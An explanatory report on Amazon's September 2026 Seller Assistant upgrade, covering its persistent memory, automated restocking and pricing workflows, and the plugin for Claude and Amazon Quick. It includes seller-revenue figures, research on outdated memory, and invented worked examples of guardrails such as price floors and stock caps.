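# Amazon's September 2026 Seller Assistant upgrade and its plugin for Claude and Amazon Quick

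## Amazon's sellers and Seller Assistant before September 2026

Seller Assistant is an AI assistant for the independent businesses that sell in Amazon's online store. It is part of Seller Central, the website where they manage their Amazon accounts. It answers questions, recommends changes and, with the seller's permission, makes some of them. On 23 September 2026 Amazon gave the assistant a lasting memory of each business and automations that keep running after the seller logs out. The same day it launched a plugin that lets sellers read their Amazon data and act on their accounts from two other AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon Quick, which Amazon makes for office work. Most public information about these tools comes from Amazon's own posts, though trade reporters have added dates and context and raised a few difficult questions.

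### The sellers and their work

Amazon buys and resells some of the goods in its store. Independent businesses, which Amazon calls "selling partners", sell the rest. They choose their products, set their prices and pay Amazon for access to its shoppers. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication on online retail, puts their number at more than 2 million. According to Amazon figures reported by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, American sellers averaged more than $290,000 in sales in 2024, and more than 55,000 of them passed $1 million. The average is higher than a typical seller's sales because the largest accounts pull it upward.

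The arrangement is about 25 years old, and Amazon nearly decided against it. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told sellers in September 2025 that the first proposal led to a long internal argument. Executives doubted that outside merchants could match Amazon's standards of customer service, according to GeekWire's account of the talk, but after weeks of discussion they concluded that more sellers would mean a wider selection and lower prices.

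Sellers use Seller Central to write product listings, set prices, track stock, handle orders and buy advertising. They can also have Amazon store and deliver their goods through Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA). Sellers using FBA ship goods in bulk to Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon packs and delivers each order. They still have to forecast demand, because they pay long-term storage fees if they send too much and run out of stock if they send too little.

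Amazon also tracks what it calls account health, which covers a seller's compliance with store policies and the quality of its customer service. Sellers can break a rule without noticing. Amazon gives the example of a product description that accidentally implies the item works as a pesticide, which would make it a regulated product and require extra documents. A new electronics listing may lack a safety certificate. The requirements vary by product and country and change over time.

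These jobs also depend on one another. A price cut speeds up sales, so the next shipment has to come sooner, which may make this week's advertising a waste of money. Seller Central holds the data for all of this, but Mary Beth Westmoreland, the Amazon vice president in charge of services for sellers, concedes in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (2026) that sellers have had to put it together by hand. Seller Assistant is her division's attempt to solve this problem.

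### How much the sellers matter to Amazon

Independent sellers sell roughly three of every five items that Amazon's customers buy, and that share has barely changed in two years. Amazon reports the money it earns from these sellers as "third-party seller services", which covers commissions, fulfilment and shipping fees, and related charges. The figure excludes the price of the goods, which goes to the seller.

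| Quarter | Seller services revenue | Sellers' share of units sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | $36.5 billion | 61% |
| Q2 2025 | $40.3 billion | 62% |
| Q3 2025 | $42.5 billion | 62% |
| Q4 2025 | $52.8 billion | 61% |
| Q1 2026 | $41.6 billion | 60% |
| Q2 2026 | $46.8 billion | 61% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.5 billion | 61% |

The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from the results Amazon published that summer, which show second-quarter growth of 16% from a year earlier. *Amazon registra crescimento de 12 por cento nas vendas líquidas* (Singh, 2026) gives $46.49 billion and growth of 9% for the third quarter.

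Much of this apparent sharp slowdown comes from the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. In 2025, it fell entirely in the third quarter. In 2026, most large countries held it in the second (Amazon, 2026), which moved fees from the third quarter to the second. Combining the two quarters removes most of the distortion. Sellers paid Amazon about $93.3 billion from April to September 2026, up about 13% from $82.8 billion in the same months of 2025.

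Seller services brought in about $188 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, a little under a quarter of Amazon's total sales. In the latest quarter, they brought in slightly more than Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's fast-growing cloud computing business. Only Amazon's own online retail sales were larger.

The figure still understates what sellers pay, because many also buy advertising to lift their products in Amazon's search results, and Amazon records that revenue separately. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports advertising revenue of $19.64 billion in the third quarter, but that total also includes spending by vendors, publishers, authors and others.

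Amazon therefore has its own stake in Seller Assistant's advice. Sending more stock to an FBA warehouse or spending more on advertising may well help the seller, but it also earns Amazon fees. GeekWire found a similar tension around the 2025 conference where Amazon presented an earlier version of the assistant. Independent surveys showed that some sellers were unhappy about rising costs, restrictive policies and unequal treatment, and the US Federal Trade Commission was pursuing an antitrust case over Amazon's treatment of sellers. Amazon denies the claims in that case.

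### The technology in plain words

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With enough training, it can answer questions, summarise a report or draft a product description. Claude is Anthropic's family of language models. Amazon makes its own family, called Nova, and is also a large investor in Anthropic.

A language model alone produces only text. An agent is a system that connects the model to other software so that it can act there, for example by changing a seller's price where a chatbot would only explain how. The model receives a goal and picks a first step, such as looking up how many units are in stock. The software carries out that step and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next step.

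To do so, the agent needs access to the software, which an application programming interface (API) can provide. An API is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Amazon's API for outside software is the Selling Partner API (SP-API). A stock-management program can use it to fetch the day's orders or submit a new price without anyone opening Seller Central.

Every API has its own format, so a developer who wants to connect an AI assistant to ten services would ordinarily have to build ten connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that removes most of that work. A service describes its tools in a common format, and any assistant that follows the standard can read the descriptions and call the tools.

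Seller Assistant runs its models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service. Amazon calls Bedrock an "inference service", meaning that it runs trained models to produce answers. Companies that use Bedrock send requests to models on Amazon's cloud, so they don't need their own AI hardware. Bedrock offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and others, so a product built on it can use models from more than one company.

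### From Project Amelia to an assistant that acts

Amazon has given two different years for the launch of Seller Assistant. In her September 2026 post, Westmoreland writes that the company launched it in 2023 as a companion that answered questions, provided insights and simplified tasks. In her September 2025 announcement for Amazon, she wrote that it was introduced "last year", meaning 2024. Digital Commerce 360 also gave the year as 2024.

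The earliest launch with a firm date was on 19 September 2024, when Amazon presented a generative AI assistant for sellers, codenamed Project Amelia and built on Bedrock (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*). Luis Rijo, who runs the digital marketing news site PPC Land, points out that Westmoreland's post doesn't mention Project Amelia or explain how a 2023 product relates to the 2024 one.

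The post's words about a 2023 launch link to Amazon's page on Project Amelia. The simplest explanation would be that the year is wrong, but Chain Store Age's *Amazon launches Agentic AI visual workspaces in seller dashboard* also gives 2023 as the year of the first release, so the date was in circulation before Westmoreland's latest post. Amazon may be counting an earlier test or a related tool. Until Amazon explains the date, 2024 is the better-documented start.

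Seller Assistant at first mainly answered questions and pointed sellers to help pages. Amazon already offered sellers other generative AI tools for narrower jobs, such as drafting a listing from a photo or a short description.

The larger change came on 17 September 2025, when Amazon announced at Accelerate, its annual conference for sellers, that Seller Assistant could now reason, plan and take action with a seller's permission. In one example, the assistant flags slow-moving inventory before storage fees fall due, then recommends which items to leave alone, mark down or remove. In another, involving pesticides, it warns the seller about the wording, explains the regulatory problem and offers several fixes. If the seller approves one, the assistant makes the change and clears the warning.

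Dharmesh Mehta, then Amazon's vice president of selling partner services, told GeekWire how the assistant was designed to work. It combines general knowledge of shopping and of what has worked for other sellers with current information about the seller's business, such as stock levels, seasonal patterns and promotions. It can then act through Amazon's internal systems and APIs. For a business that depends on the holidays, it could calculate how many units to send to FBA, wait for approval, schedule the shipments and produce the shipping labels.

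Some of what Amazon announced was not yet available. Amazon wrote much of the announcement in the future tense and told sellers that more capabilities would arrive over the following months. The upgraded assistant was first available to sellers in the US store at no extra charge, with other countries to follow. It ran on both Nova and Claude. The 2026 post names only Claude, and Rijo notes that Amazon has not said whether the assistant still uses Nova.

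In early 2026 Amazon added the canvas, a visual workspace that Seller Assistant builds from a seller's data to answer questions. Chain Store Age reported that it launched for sellers in the United States and the United Kingdom, again at no extra cost, and that it could initially analyze performance trends. Amazon planned to bring it to more countries and languages later in the year. In April 2026 Amazon made a smaller addition, letting the assistant check whether individual variations of a product are eligible to share customer reviews.

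Sellers still had to remember to ask the 2025 version of Seller Assistant for help, even with checks that followed the same pattern every day. They could request a price change or a restocking plan, and the assistant would work through the problem and carry out the answer with their permission. Amazon had promoted this version as proactive and available around the clock, and said it monitored accounts and raised alerts unprompted, but a year later Westmoreland wrote that it had "acted when sellers asked".

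### The announcement of 23 September 2026

Amazon presented its answer at the next Accelerate, the seventh, in Seattle from 22 to 24 September 2026. It published Westmoreland's post on its corporate news site on the second day, and also put a shorter version on its seller forum.

The announcement had four parts. Seller Assistant now retains each seller's pricing patterns, inventory cycles and growth goals between conversations. Workflows, which are automations that a seller sets up, detect and respond to conditions such as low stock even when the seller is away. The Selling Partner plugin makes the assistant available in Amazon Quick and, as a beta, in Claude, for sellers in Amazon's US stores. Sellers worldwide who sign up by 31 December 2026 get a free year of Quick Plus, a paid plan for Amazon Quick, for the main account holder and two other users.

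## How the assistant remembers a business and forms a recommendation

Westmoreland gives the example of a seller asking Seller Assistant how a product is performing. The assistant can go further than an ordinary sales report, which would show a chart. It can identify a "competitive signal", connect it to an opportunity for advertising or cross-promotion, assess whether the listing could be better, and draft a recommendation.

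She doesn't define a competitive signal or walk through a real case, so an invented example may help. Suppose a seller of camping lanterns has lost a fifth of its sales in two weeks. The assistant finds in the sales records that as many shoppers open the product page as before, but fewer of them buy. It then finds that a rival's similar lantern now costs $4 less. Combined with this price, the advertising data shows that the seller is paying for clicks from people who then buy the cheaper lantern. Promoting the lantern to shoppers who are buying the seller's tents might work better. The listing also doesn't mention that the seller's lantern has a longer battery life than its rival. The assistant drafts a recommendation to keep the price, add the battery life to the listing and move some of the advertising budget.

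The assistant links these facts, and an early mistake will carry through to its recommendation. If sales fell only because the camping season was over, its advice about advertising would be based on the wrong cause.

Westmoreland says every suggestion comes with its reasoning, so that sellers can evaluate it, adjust it or explore alternatives. The lantern seller could open the rival's page and see whether the price fell. The stated reasoning is good for checking facts like this, but less reliable for checking how the assistant reached its suggestion. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the explanation may omit something that influenced the result.

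In *Amazon Seller Assistant*, a guide for customers of the catalogue software Zentail, Sugarman explains that an account administrator also sets each user's access, and that users with less access get shallower answers. He warns that Zentail can overwrite changes made through Seller Assistant the next time it syncs with Amazon, so the lantern seller might approve the new description and then lose it.

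### Comparing options on the canvas

Sellers can weigh several options in the canvas, a visual workspace that Amazon launched in early March (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Its charts, figures and possible actions change as the conversation goes on.

Restocking is the most detailed of Amazon's launch examples. The canvas would show three options: restock now, wait to gauge demand, or discount the excess. It would project how each would affect revenue, cash flow, storage fees, competitive position and the risk of running out of stock. The seller could then ask what happens if demand drops 10%, or if a discount replaces the new order.

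Some of this is simple arithmetic. Say the lantern seller has 600 units, sells 20 a day and needs 25 days to get a new shipment into Amazon's warehouses. The stock will last 30 days, so the seller has five days to place the order. If demand drops 10%, the stock will last about 33 days. If a discount lifts sales to 30 a day, it will run out in 20 days, before even an order placed today could arrive. Predicting how much a discount would lift sales is harder, and Amazon hasn't reported how closely the canvas's projections match actual results.

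Much of the canvas was still planned in March. Apart from the analysis of performance trends, Amazon described most of its features in the future tense, including help with marketing and product launches. By September, Westmoreland wrote that sellers could now model scenarios, compare pricing strategies and diagnose advertising campaigns with live data. She didn't say whether the restocking and product-launch tools were also available.

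### Which models Amazon names

In 2025, Amazon named both Nova and Claude as part of Seller Assistant, and GeekWire specified Claude 4. Amazon named both again when it launched the canvas in March 2026, so Nova was still part of the system then. In a post six months later, Westmoreland named only Claude, without a version.

Amazon may have dropped Nova in between, or it may have left it out of a post that was partly about a new plugin for Claude. The missing version number matters more for judging the assistant, because models differ widely in how well they handle old information.

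### What the assistant keeps between conversations

The assistant can give an answer specific to one business without a lasting memory, because it can look up the account's records each time. In a testimonial on Amazon's *Seller Assistant* page, which doesn't mention the new memory, a seller with hundreds of products already says the assistant knows his catalogue "inside and out".

Rijo calls memory the main technical change in the September release, but Amazon doesn't define the pricing patterns, inventory cycles and growth goals that the assistant now retains. A pricing pattern might be a discount every January, and an inventory cycle might be a large order every six weeks. Both would appear in the account's records, but a growth goal might not, in which case the assistant would have to learn it from the seller or guess it.

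Two sellers with identical sales figures can get opposite advice if their goals differ. A lantern seller who wants more profit per sale might keep the price and improve the listing, while one who wants to clear the warehouse before a new model arrives might match the rival's price at once.

Westmoreland says the memory carries over between Seller Central, Amazon Quick and Claude, so sellers don't lose context when they switch. This suggests a seller could state a goal in one place and not have to repeat it in another. Amazon hasn't explained whether conversations in Claude or Quick add to the memory or only draw on it.

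Amazon hasn't described how Seller Assistant's memory works, and it may differ from the usual design described here. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers usually build memory as separate software around it. After a conversation, a program picks out statements worth keeping, such as "wants to clear lantern stock by March", and saves them as short notes. When the seller asks a new question, the program searches for notes with shared words or similar meaning. It then adds the best matches to the model's input, along with the question and any fresh account data.

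A system of this kind "learns" a business by adding to a store of notes, while the model stays the same. The quality of its advice depends on which notes the program saves, finds and discards. Westmoreland writes that recommendations "sharpen with every interaction", but she gives no measurements, and research on similar systems shows that extra notes can make answers worse.

### When the memory is out of date

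The assistant's memory of a business can become outdated without the seller correcting it. Suppose it holds a note that lanterns take six weeks to arrive by sea, and months later the seller mentions a new supplier an hour's drive away. The note is now wrong, even though the seller never said the delivery time had changed.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of problem with 400 scenarios from everyday life. In one, a user talks about cycling to work and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both conversations among unrelated ones and asked three questions about each scenario. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% of answers correct, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. They didn't test Claude, and stronger models have come out since.

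Gemini's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the scenarios where old and new statements concerned the same fact, it was right 92% of the time when the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when their question took the old fact for granted. A seller who asks "since my lanterns take six weeks to arrive, when should I reorder?" is taking the six weeks for granted, probably without noticing.

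Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all running on the older GPT-4o-mini. The best of them, LightMem, raised the score from 8.7% to 17.8%. For questions that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the newer information 77.5% of the time, but the answer was wrong in 99% of those cases. The researchers then built a prototype that reviews old notes whenever new information arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. With the same GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68%, higher than Gemini scored without the prototype. The design of a memory system can therefore matter as much as the strength of the model, and Amazon has disclosed little about either.

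An outdated note can mislead a model even when the correct one is beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the correct statement sat among three unrelated ones. When an outdated version of the answer replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the outdated version. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the "current" facts were deliberately false, such as one naming Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models' general knowledge may have led them to choose the older statement.

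Seller Assistant has an advantage over many of these systems because it can compare its notes with live account data. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested a simplified version of that comparison on four small Qwen models. When an outdated note was the only source, the models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. When the input also contained the correct current value, the largest model ignored an ordinary outdated note every time. But it followed the note in 94% to 100% of cases in the two hardest versions of the test, where the researchers had made the note look more recent and trustworthy than the current value.

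A real system could create the same problem by accident. If a seller mentions last spring's price in a conversation today, the program might save the old price under today's date. Resolving such conflicts before they reached the models brought all four close to perfect accuracy.

These results suggest that growth goals are the riskiest part of the assistant's memory. The assistant can check a remembered price or stock level against the seller's account, but it has no such record for goals. If a seller abandons a plan to clear stock, the assistant could keep recommending price cuts, each time with a sensible explanation.

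Errors in saved notes can also spread to later work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when agents saved records of past tasks and reused them as examples, faulty records led to errors in later tasks. In tests on an agent called AgentDriver, versions that stored everything or filtered only loosely fell further behind a version with error-free examples over time. A version with strict filtering started slowly but overtook the error-free one after about 2,000 tasks. Amazon hasn't said whether Seller Assistant saves its own past recommendations or how it would filter out the bad ones.

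### What sellers can see and change

Amazon didn't say in its announcement whether sellers can view, correct or delete what the assistant remembers, such as a goal they have abandoned. It also didn't say how long the assistant keeps each item, whether sellers can turn the memory off, or whether everyone with access to an account shares one memory. A shared memory could cause trouble if, for example, the owner wants to expand and the warehouse manager wants to hold less stock. No public Amazon help page on these points has turned up, though the help pages inside Seller Central may cover them.

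Shopify, which provides software for running online shops, is more open about its assistant, Sidekick. According to Shopify's *Sidekick memory and personalization*, Sidekick remembers past conversations for about three months and can refer to roughly the last 12 hours of activity in the shop's administration pages. Merchants can ask for a summary of what it remembers, tell it to forget specific details, or switch memory off before starting a conversation. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete saved preferences, which merchants have to remove separately.

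Without comparable instructions from Amazon, a seller whose plans have changed would do well to tell the assistant that the old goal no longer applies, then check whether the next recommendation still relies on it.

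## How a workflow turns a seller's instruction into action

With a workflow, the seller gives an instruction once and the assistant keeps applying it, including at night. A seller who asks for a recommendation can read it first and reject it if it reflects an outdated goal. A workflow doesn't include that review before each action, so the seller has to do most of the thinking at the start.

Westmoreland names three kinds of routine work that suit workflows: checking stock thresholds, watching competitors' prices and reviewing account health alerts.

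### From a sentence to a standing automation

The seller first describes the task in everyday language and then sets limits on it, according to a column by a Taiwanese e-commerce consultant, *【亞馬遜AI】後台開放Claude 賣家免登入就操盤* (張, 2026). For example, the instruction "when my steel water bottles run low, restock them" leaves out what stock level counts as low, how many bottles to order, and whether bottles already on a ship count as stock. If the seller doesn't specify these details, the assistant has to guess or ask.

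Amazon calls these limits guardrails. In a restocking workflow, "Restock when fewer than 800 bottles are left" is the condition that starts the workflow, and "never hold more than 1,700, counting those on the way" is a guardrail. If the seller writes only the first, the automation has no upper limit on stock.

Next the seller decides how much authority to give the workflow. 張 writes that it can either give recommendations only or carry out the work once the seller has approved it. It is less clear what that approval covers while the seller is asleep. A recommendation made at 3 a.m. has no effect until someone reads it. A five-hour delay makes no difference to a shipment that takes a month to arrive, but a rival's overnight discount may be over before the seller reads the suggestion to match it.

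Recommend-only mode has the smallest drawback for the seller in restocking, where a mistake ties up the most money. Speed helps more with pricing, and the seller can reverse a bad price in seconds, though not the sales made at that price.

Once the workflow is running, it monitors the account. In the usual design for such systems, ordinary software does this, because comparing a stock count with 800 doesn't require a language model. When the count crosses that threshold, the software calls the model and gives it the instruction, the limits and the current data. The model works out what has changed and selects a response, which other software carries out. Amazon may build its workflows differently.

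Finally, the assistant logs what it did. Amazon's pesticide example from 2025 suggests what an entry might contain. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon AI Agent Can Reason, Plan, and Help Sellers Take Action* reports that after fixing the listing, the assistant showed the seller the change and the status "ACCEPTED". In Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* for developers, that status means only that a submission has passed its first checks and gone on for further processing. If the assistant uses the word in the same sense, a seller should still check the live listing.

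### Amazon's two examples

One of Amazon's own examples concerns reviews. A top-ten product falls below four stars, and the workflow notices and prepares a response plan.

Automatic monitoring isn't new. Jungle Scout's *Instant notifications for your Amazon business* advertises alerts that go out when a product's rating drops below a threshold the seller sets to the decimal, even if the seller isn't logged in. The seller still has to find out why the rating fell and what to do about it.

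A drop below four stars can mean different things depending on how many reviews a product has. On a simple average, a new product with two five-star reviews falls to 3.7 after a single one-star review, which may come from one unlucky customer. A product with 500 reviews averaging 4.1 would need 17 one-star reviews in a row to fall below four, and that probably means something has gone wrong with the product. Amazon's published ratings aren't simple averages, so the real numbers would differ.

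A model that reads the reviews could tell these cases apart. If most of the 17 complain of a leaking lid and all of them arrived after the latest shipment, a sensible plan would be to stop selling that batch, contact the supplier and help the buyers. Amazon's *Customer Reviews* describes an existing tool for the last step, which lets brands sort for reviews with fewer than three stars and message those customers to offer a courtesy refund or support.

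Even in this example, "top ten" could mean the ten products with the highest unit sales, revenue or profit, and the list changes from month to month. A seller who doesn't specify may find that the workflow has been monitoring the wrong products.

In Amazon's other example, a workflow finds an opening in a product category that calls for new prices and listings. Unlike a rating below four stars, an opening isn't defined by a number. It might be a rival that has run out of stock, or a rise in searches for a product that few sellers offer. The model has to judge whether the opening is real, how long it will last and which products could fill it, and a wrong judgement could change several prices and listings at once. The seller can check a star rating at a glance, but checking an opening takes about as much research as finding one. This kind of workflow is therefore a poor candidate for acting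 alone, at least until the seller has seen a good number of its suggestions.

### What changes when a model interprets the rule

Amazon offered automation long before workflows, and its *Ecommerce automation* guide covers listing, pricing and fulfilment. The tool most similar to a pricing workflow is Automate Pricing, which follows fixed rules in Seller Central. The seller chooses some products, picks a rule and sets a minimum price. Many rules refer to the Featured Offer, the offer a shopper gets by pressing "Add to Cart" when several sellers offer the same product. A typical rule keeps the seller's price ten cents below the Featured Offer.

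Outside software can do the same through the Selling Partner API. The developer guide describes software that subscribes to a notification Amazon sends when any of the top 20 competing offers changes. The software calculates a new price without accounting for why the offer changed, then submits it. Amazon either accepts the submission or returns a list of problems to fix.

A rule based only on prices will cut a seller's price even when the seller has lost the Featured Offer because a rival delivers faster. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s AI Assistant Can Now Tell You Why You’re Losing the Buy* advises sellers to ask Seller Assistant about the cause before they change their prices. The assistant sorts the possible causes into four categories, including price and delivery speed, and can examine ten products in one conversation. If several have the same delivery problem, the seller should look at how the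 goods reach customers, since lower prices would only reduce the profit on each sale.

EcomCrew describes a conversation in which a person reads the diagnosis and then decides what to do. A workflow could in principle make the same diagnosis at 3 a.m. and leave the price unchanged, which is the best argument for using a model to decide when the rule applies.

The seller loses predictability. A seller can work out in advance what price "ten cents below the Featured Offer, but never below $22.36" will produce in any situation, but not what the model will do with "Stay competitive without giving away too much profit". The model might match a rival's price on Monday and leave the price unchanged on Thursday, with a plausible reason each time, and a small change in the instruction's wording might change both decisions. It can also misread the cause, and an outdated goal in the assistant's memory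 could influence a decision that nobody reviews beforehand.

A fixed rule can fail just as badly, but it fails the same way every time, which makes the fault easier to find. The two approaches can also work together, with the model choosing a price and a simple check rejecting anything below the floor.

If the price floor is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the model will usually obey it but may overlook or misread it. The check doesn't depend on the model's reading if separate software compares each proposed price with the floor before submitting it. HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*, an article on Amazon's own uses of generative AI, argues that systems running without a user need stronger guardrails and more thorough testing than chat assistants, whose users catch mistakes as they go. A seller setting up a workflow should therefore try to find out how it enforces the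 floor. Seller Central already lets sellers record a minimum price for each listing, and doing so gives some protection outside the workflow.

### An invented restocking workflow

Suppose a seller sells 20 steel water bottles a day, and a new order takes 30 days to get from the supplier to Amazon's warehouse. The seller also wants 200 spare bottles, known as safety stock, in case sales pick up or the ship is late. The reorder point is the stock level at which to place the next order:

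20 bottles a day × 30 days + 200 spare = 800 bottles

If the seller orders when 800 are left, 600 will sell during the wait and the new shipment will arrive with 200 still on the shelf. The seller tells the assistant to check the stock every morning and order 900 more whenever it is at 800 or below. (Amazon's published examples of restocking mostly concern shipments into its own warehouses, so a real workflow might only draft the supplier's order for the seller to send.)

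The instruction contains an expensive mistake because it ignores bottles already on order. On the first morning, the stock is 800 and the workflow orders 900 bottles. On the second, the first order is still on a ship and the stock is 780, which is below 800, so the workflow orders another 900. It repeats this every morning until the first shipment arrives. By then it has placed 30 orders totaling 27,000 bottles, which at $12 each cost $324,000 and would take almost four years to sell.

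A person would stop after the first order without being told. A good model might too, since it can interpret "restock" sensibly, but the seller shouldn't depend on that. Instead, the workflow should count the bottles on order as well as those in the warehouse. On the second morning the total would then be 1,680, well above the reorder point, so the workflow wouldn't place another order.

A guardrail protects the seller who forgets this. A cap of 1,700 bottles in the warehouse and on the way leaves just enough room for the first order and blocks the second. But the cap has to be about the right size. 張 gives a stock limit set too high as an example of an error that a workflow will keep repeating. If the bottle seller typed 8,000 by accident, the workflow would place eight orders in eight days before the cap stopped it, buying 7,200 bottles, or a year's sales, for $86,400.

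A cap on the number of open orders would work better here, because "one at a time" is hard to mistype. A spending limit would also work better, because a seller usually knows the most they want to spend, even if they can't say offhand how many bottles would be too many.

The reorder point also goes out of date when sales change. If sales double to 40 a day before Christmas, 800 bottles will last only 20 days, and the seller will have none for the last ten days of the wait. The reorder point should then be 1,400. If sales fall to five a day in January, it should be 350, and a workflow that keeps reordering at 800 will buy more when the seller still has 160 days of stock.

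A workflow told to "keep enough stock to cover the delivery time, plus 200" could recalculate how much stock is needed as sales change, which a fixed threshold can't do. But it would have to judge which changes will last. A one-week coupon might double sales, and a workflow that mistook the increase for lasting demand would order far too much. The seller could let it place orders of the usual size and require it to ask before placing a larger one.

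### An invented pricing workflow

The same seller pays $12 for each bottle and $5 for Amazon to pack and deliver it. Amazon also takes a fee of 15% of the price. The seller wants at least $2 of profit on each sale, so the 85% of the price left after the fee has to cover $19:

($12 + $5 + $2) ÷ 0.85 = $22.35, or $22.36 after rounding up to the next cent

| Price | Amazon's 15% fee | Bottle and fulfilment | Profit or loss |
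| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25.00 | $3.75 | $17.00 | $4.25 |
| $22.36 | $3.35 | $17.00 | $2.01 |
| $20.00 | $3.00 | $17.00 | $0.00 |
| $19.00 | $2.85 | $17.00 | –$0.85 |

Suppose the seller writes "match the lowest price for this bottle" and sets no floor. A rival drops to $19, perhaps to clear old stock, and the workflow lowers the seller's price to match. The seller now loses 85 cents on every bottle, or $17 a day at 20 bottles, which is easy to miss in a busy account. The dashboard may even look better, because the lower price brings in more orders. If sales double, the daily loss rises to $34.

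The restocking workflow can then make things worse by treating the 40 sales a day as real demand and raising its reorder point to 1,400. It then buys more bottles while the other automation sells them at a loss. Both are following their instructions, so a seller who reviewed them separately might find nothing wrong.

A floor of $22.36 would prevent all this, because the workflow would cut the price to $22.36 and no lower. The seller would lose some sales to the cheaper rival, which is intended because those sales weren't worth having.

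A price war leads to the same result in small steps. Suppose a rival also uses software, and each side responds to the other by going five cents lower. If one of them moves every 15 minutes, the price falls from $25 to the break-even point of $20 in 25 hours, though no single cut would look alarming in the log. 張 also warns about workflows that chase a competitor in a price war, and says that one poorly tested setting during the busy fourth quarter could reduce the whole season's profit.

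With a price floor, the seller would still end up near $22.36 within a day, earning less than half the original profit on each bottle. A second limit, on how far the price may move, would stop the decline sooner. If the workflow had to stop and ask the seller after lowering a price by 5% in one day, it would pause at $23.75, and the seller could decide whether this rival was worth following.

Price floors, like reorder points, go out of date. If the supplier raises its price from $12 to $14, a sale at $22.36 earns one cent. The seller would have to raise the floor to $24.71 to keep earning $2. The calculation also leaves out advertising, returns and storage, so a careful seller would start with a higher floor.

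A pricing mistake can cause losses before anyone notices it. Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, can watch a product for Prime members and buy it within 30 minutes of its reaching a target price, according to the seller newsletter SellerBites. The feature covers only goods in FBA and buys one unit per request, but many shoppers can be waiting for the same product. If a workflow priced the $25 bottle at $2.50, the seller would lose almost $15 on each one sold. A limit on daily price changes would block that error even if the seller had never calculated a minimum price.

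### When two programs control the same price

Many sellers already use other software to manage their listings, and it may conflict with a workflow. Zentail's syncs, for example, can undo Seller Assistant's changes. Suppose a workflow lowers the bottle's price from $25 to $23 and Zentail changes it back to $25 an hour later. The workflow detects that the price is too high and lowers it again. This could continue for weeks, with the log recording each of the workflow's changes as successful.

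A cap on the number of price changes per day would help, especially if the workflow alerted the seller when it reached the cap. A price floor or ceiling would not help, since both prices are within bounds. The lasting solution is to let only one program set each price.

No public list of Seller Assistant's guardrails has turned up, so some of the limits described here may not be available. Sellers who can't set a spending cap or a limit on daily changes can still keep the workflow in recommend-only mode.

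張 suggests starting there in any case, with one low-risk product and a simple task: send an alert when stock falls below a threshold and draft a restocking order. After a week or two without problems, the seller can add products and let the workflow act. In the bottle example, the trial would expose the double-ordering mistake at no cost on the second morning, when another draft for 900 bottles appeared. But the trial only works if stock falls below the threshold during that time. A seller with full shelves could set the threshold above the current stock for a few days to see what the workflow does.

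## How the plugin connects a seller's account to Claude and Amazon Quick

Sellers normally use Seller Assistant and its workflows inside Seller Central. The Selling Partner plugin lets them work on the same account from Claude or Amazon Quick. For example, a seller reading a supplier's email in either assistant can ask about stock or change a price in the same conversation. Westmoreland said in an interview that the vision was that sellers would "never have to log into Seller Central" (quoted in Wheatley, *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI*, 2026).

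### Who can use it

Westmoreland, writing for Amazon, says the plugin is "launching first with" Amazon Quick and is "in beta" with Claude, so the Quick version is a full release and only the Claude version is a beta, or test version. Wheatley calls the whole plugin a beta. Rijo does too in his article's summary, but his opening sentence uses the word only for Claude. Both versions of the plugin cover only Amazon's US stores.

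According to Nova's *Amazon MCP servers compared*, sellers who want to use the plugin with Claude need a Professional selling plan, Amazon's monthly subscription for businesses, and have to join a waitlist. (Nova is a software firm that sells a rival connector. It isn't part of Amazon, though Amazon's language models are also called Nova.) 張 reports the same two conditions but applies them to the whole plugin. Nova's version fits Amazon's wording better, but sellers without a Professional plan may not be able to connect through Quick either, because AWS says the Selling Partner API also requires that plan.

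### Signing in

Amazon says sellers can connect an account in about 60 seconds without writing code. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude to your favorite apps*, connectors in its directory typically use OAuth, a standard that gives one service limited access to another without revealing the user's password. The plugin probably does too.

In an OAuth sign-in, Claude sends the seller to Amazon's login page. The seller signs in there, sees what access Claude is requesting and approves it. Amazon then gives Claude a token, a long string of characters that gives access to certain parts of the account. Claude attaches the token to each later request, and Amazon can cancel the token without the seller having to change a password. The connector's terms and privacy policy usually appear during this process and are worth taking the time to read.

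Wheatley reports that the seller also chooses which types of data the plugin may use. It isn't clear how finely Amazon divides them. If a cautious seller allowed access to stock levels but not sales figures, the assistant could report that 410 bottles are left but couldn't estimate how soon they will sell out.

### What MCP does, and the "Selling Partner Connector"

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers a service's tools to an assistant. Each tool has a set of inputs. For example, an inventory tool might take a product code and return the number of units available. Amazon Ads describes its own MCP server as a translation layer between ordinary language and structured API calls.

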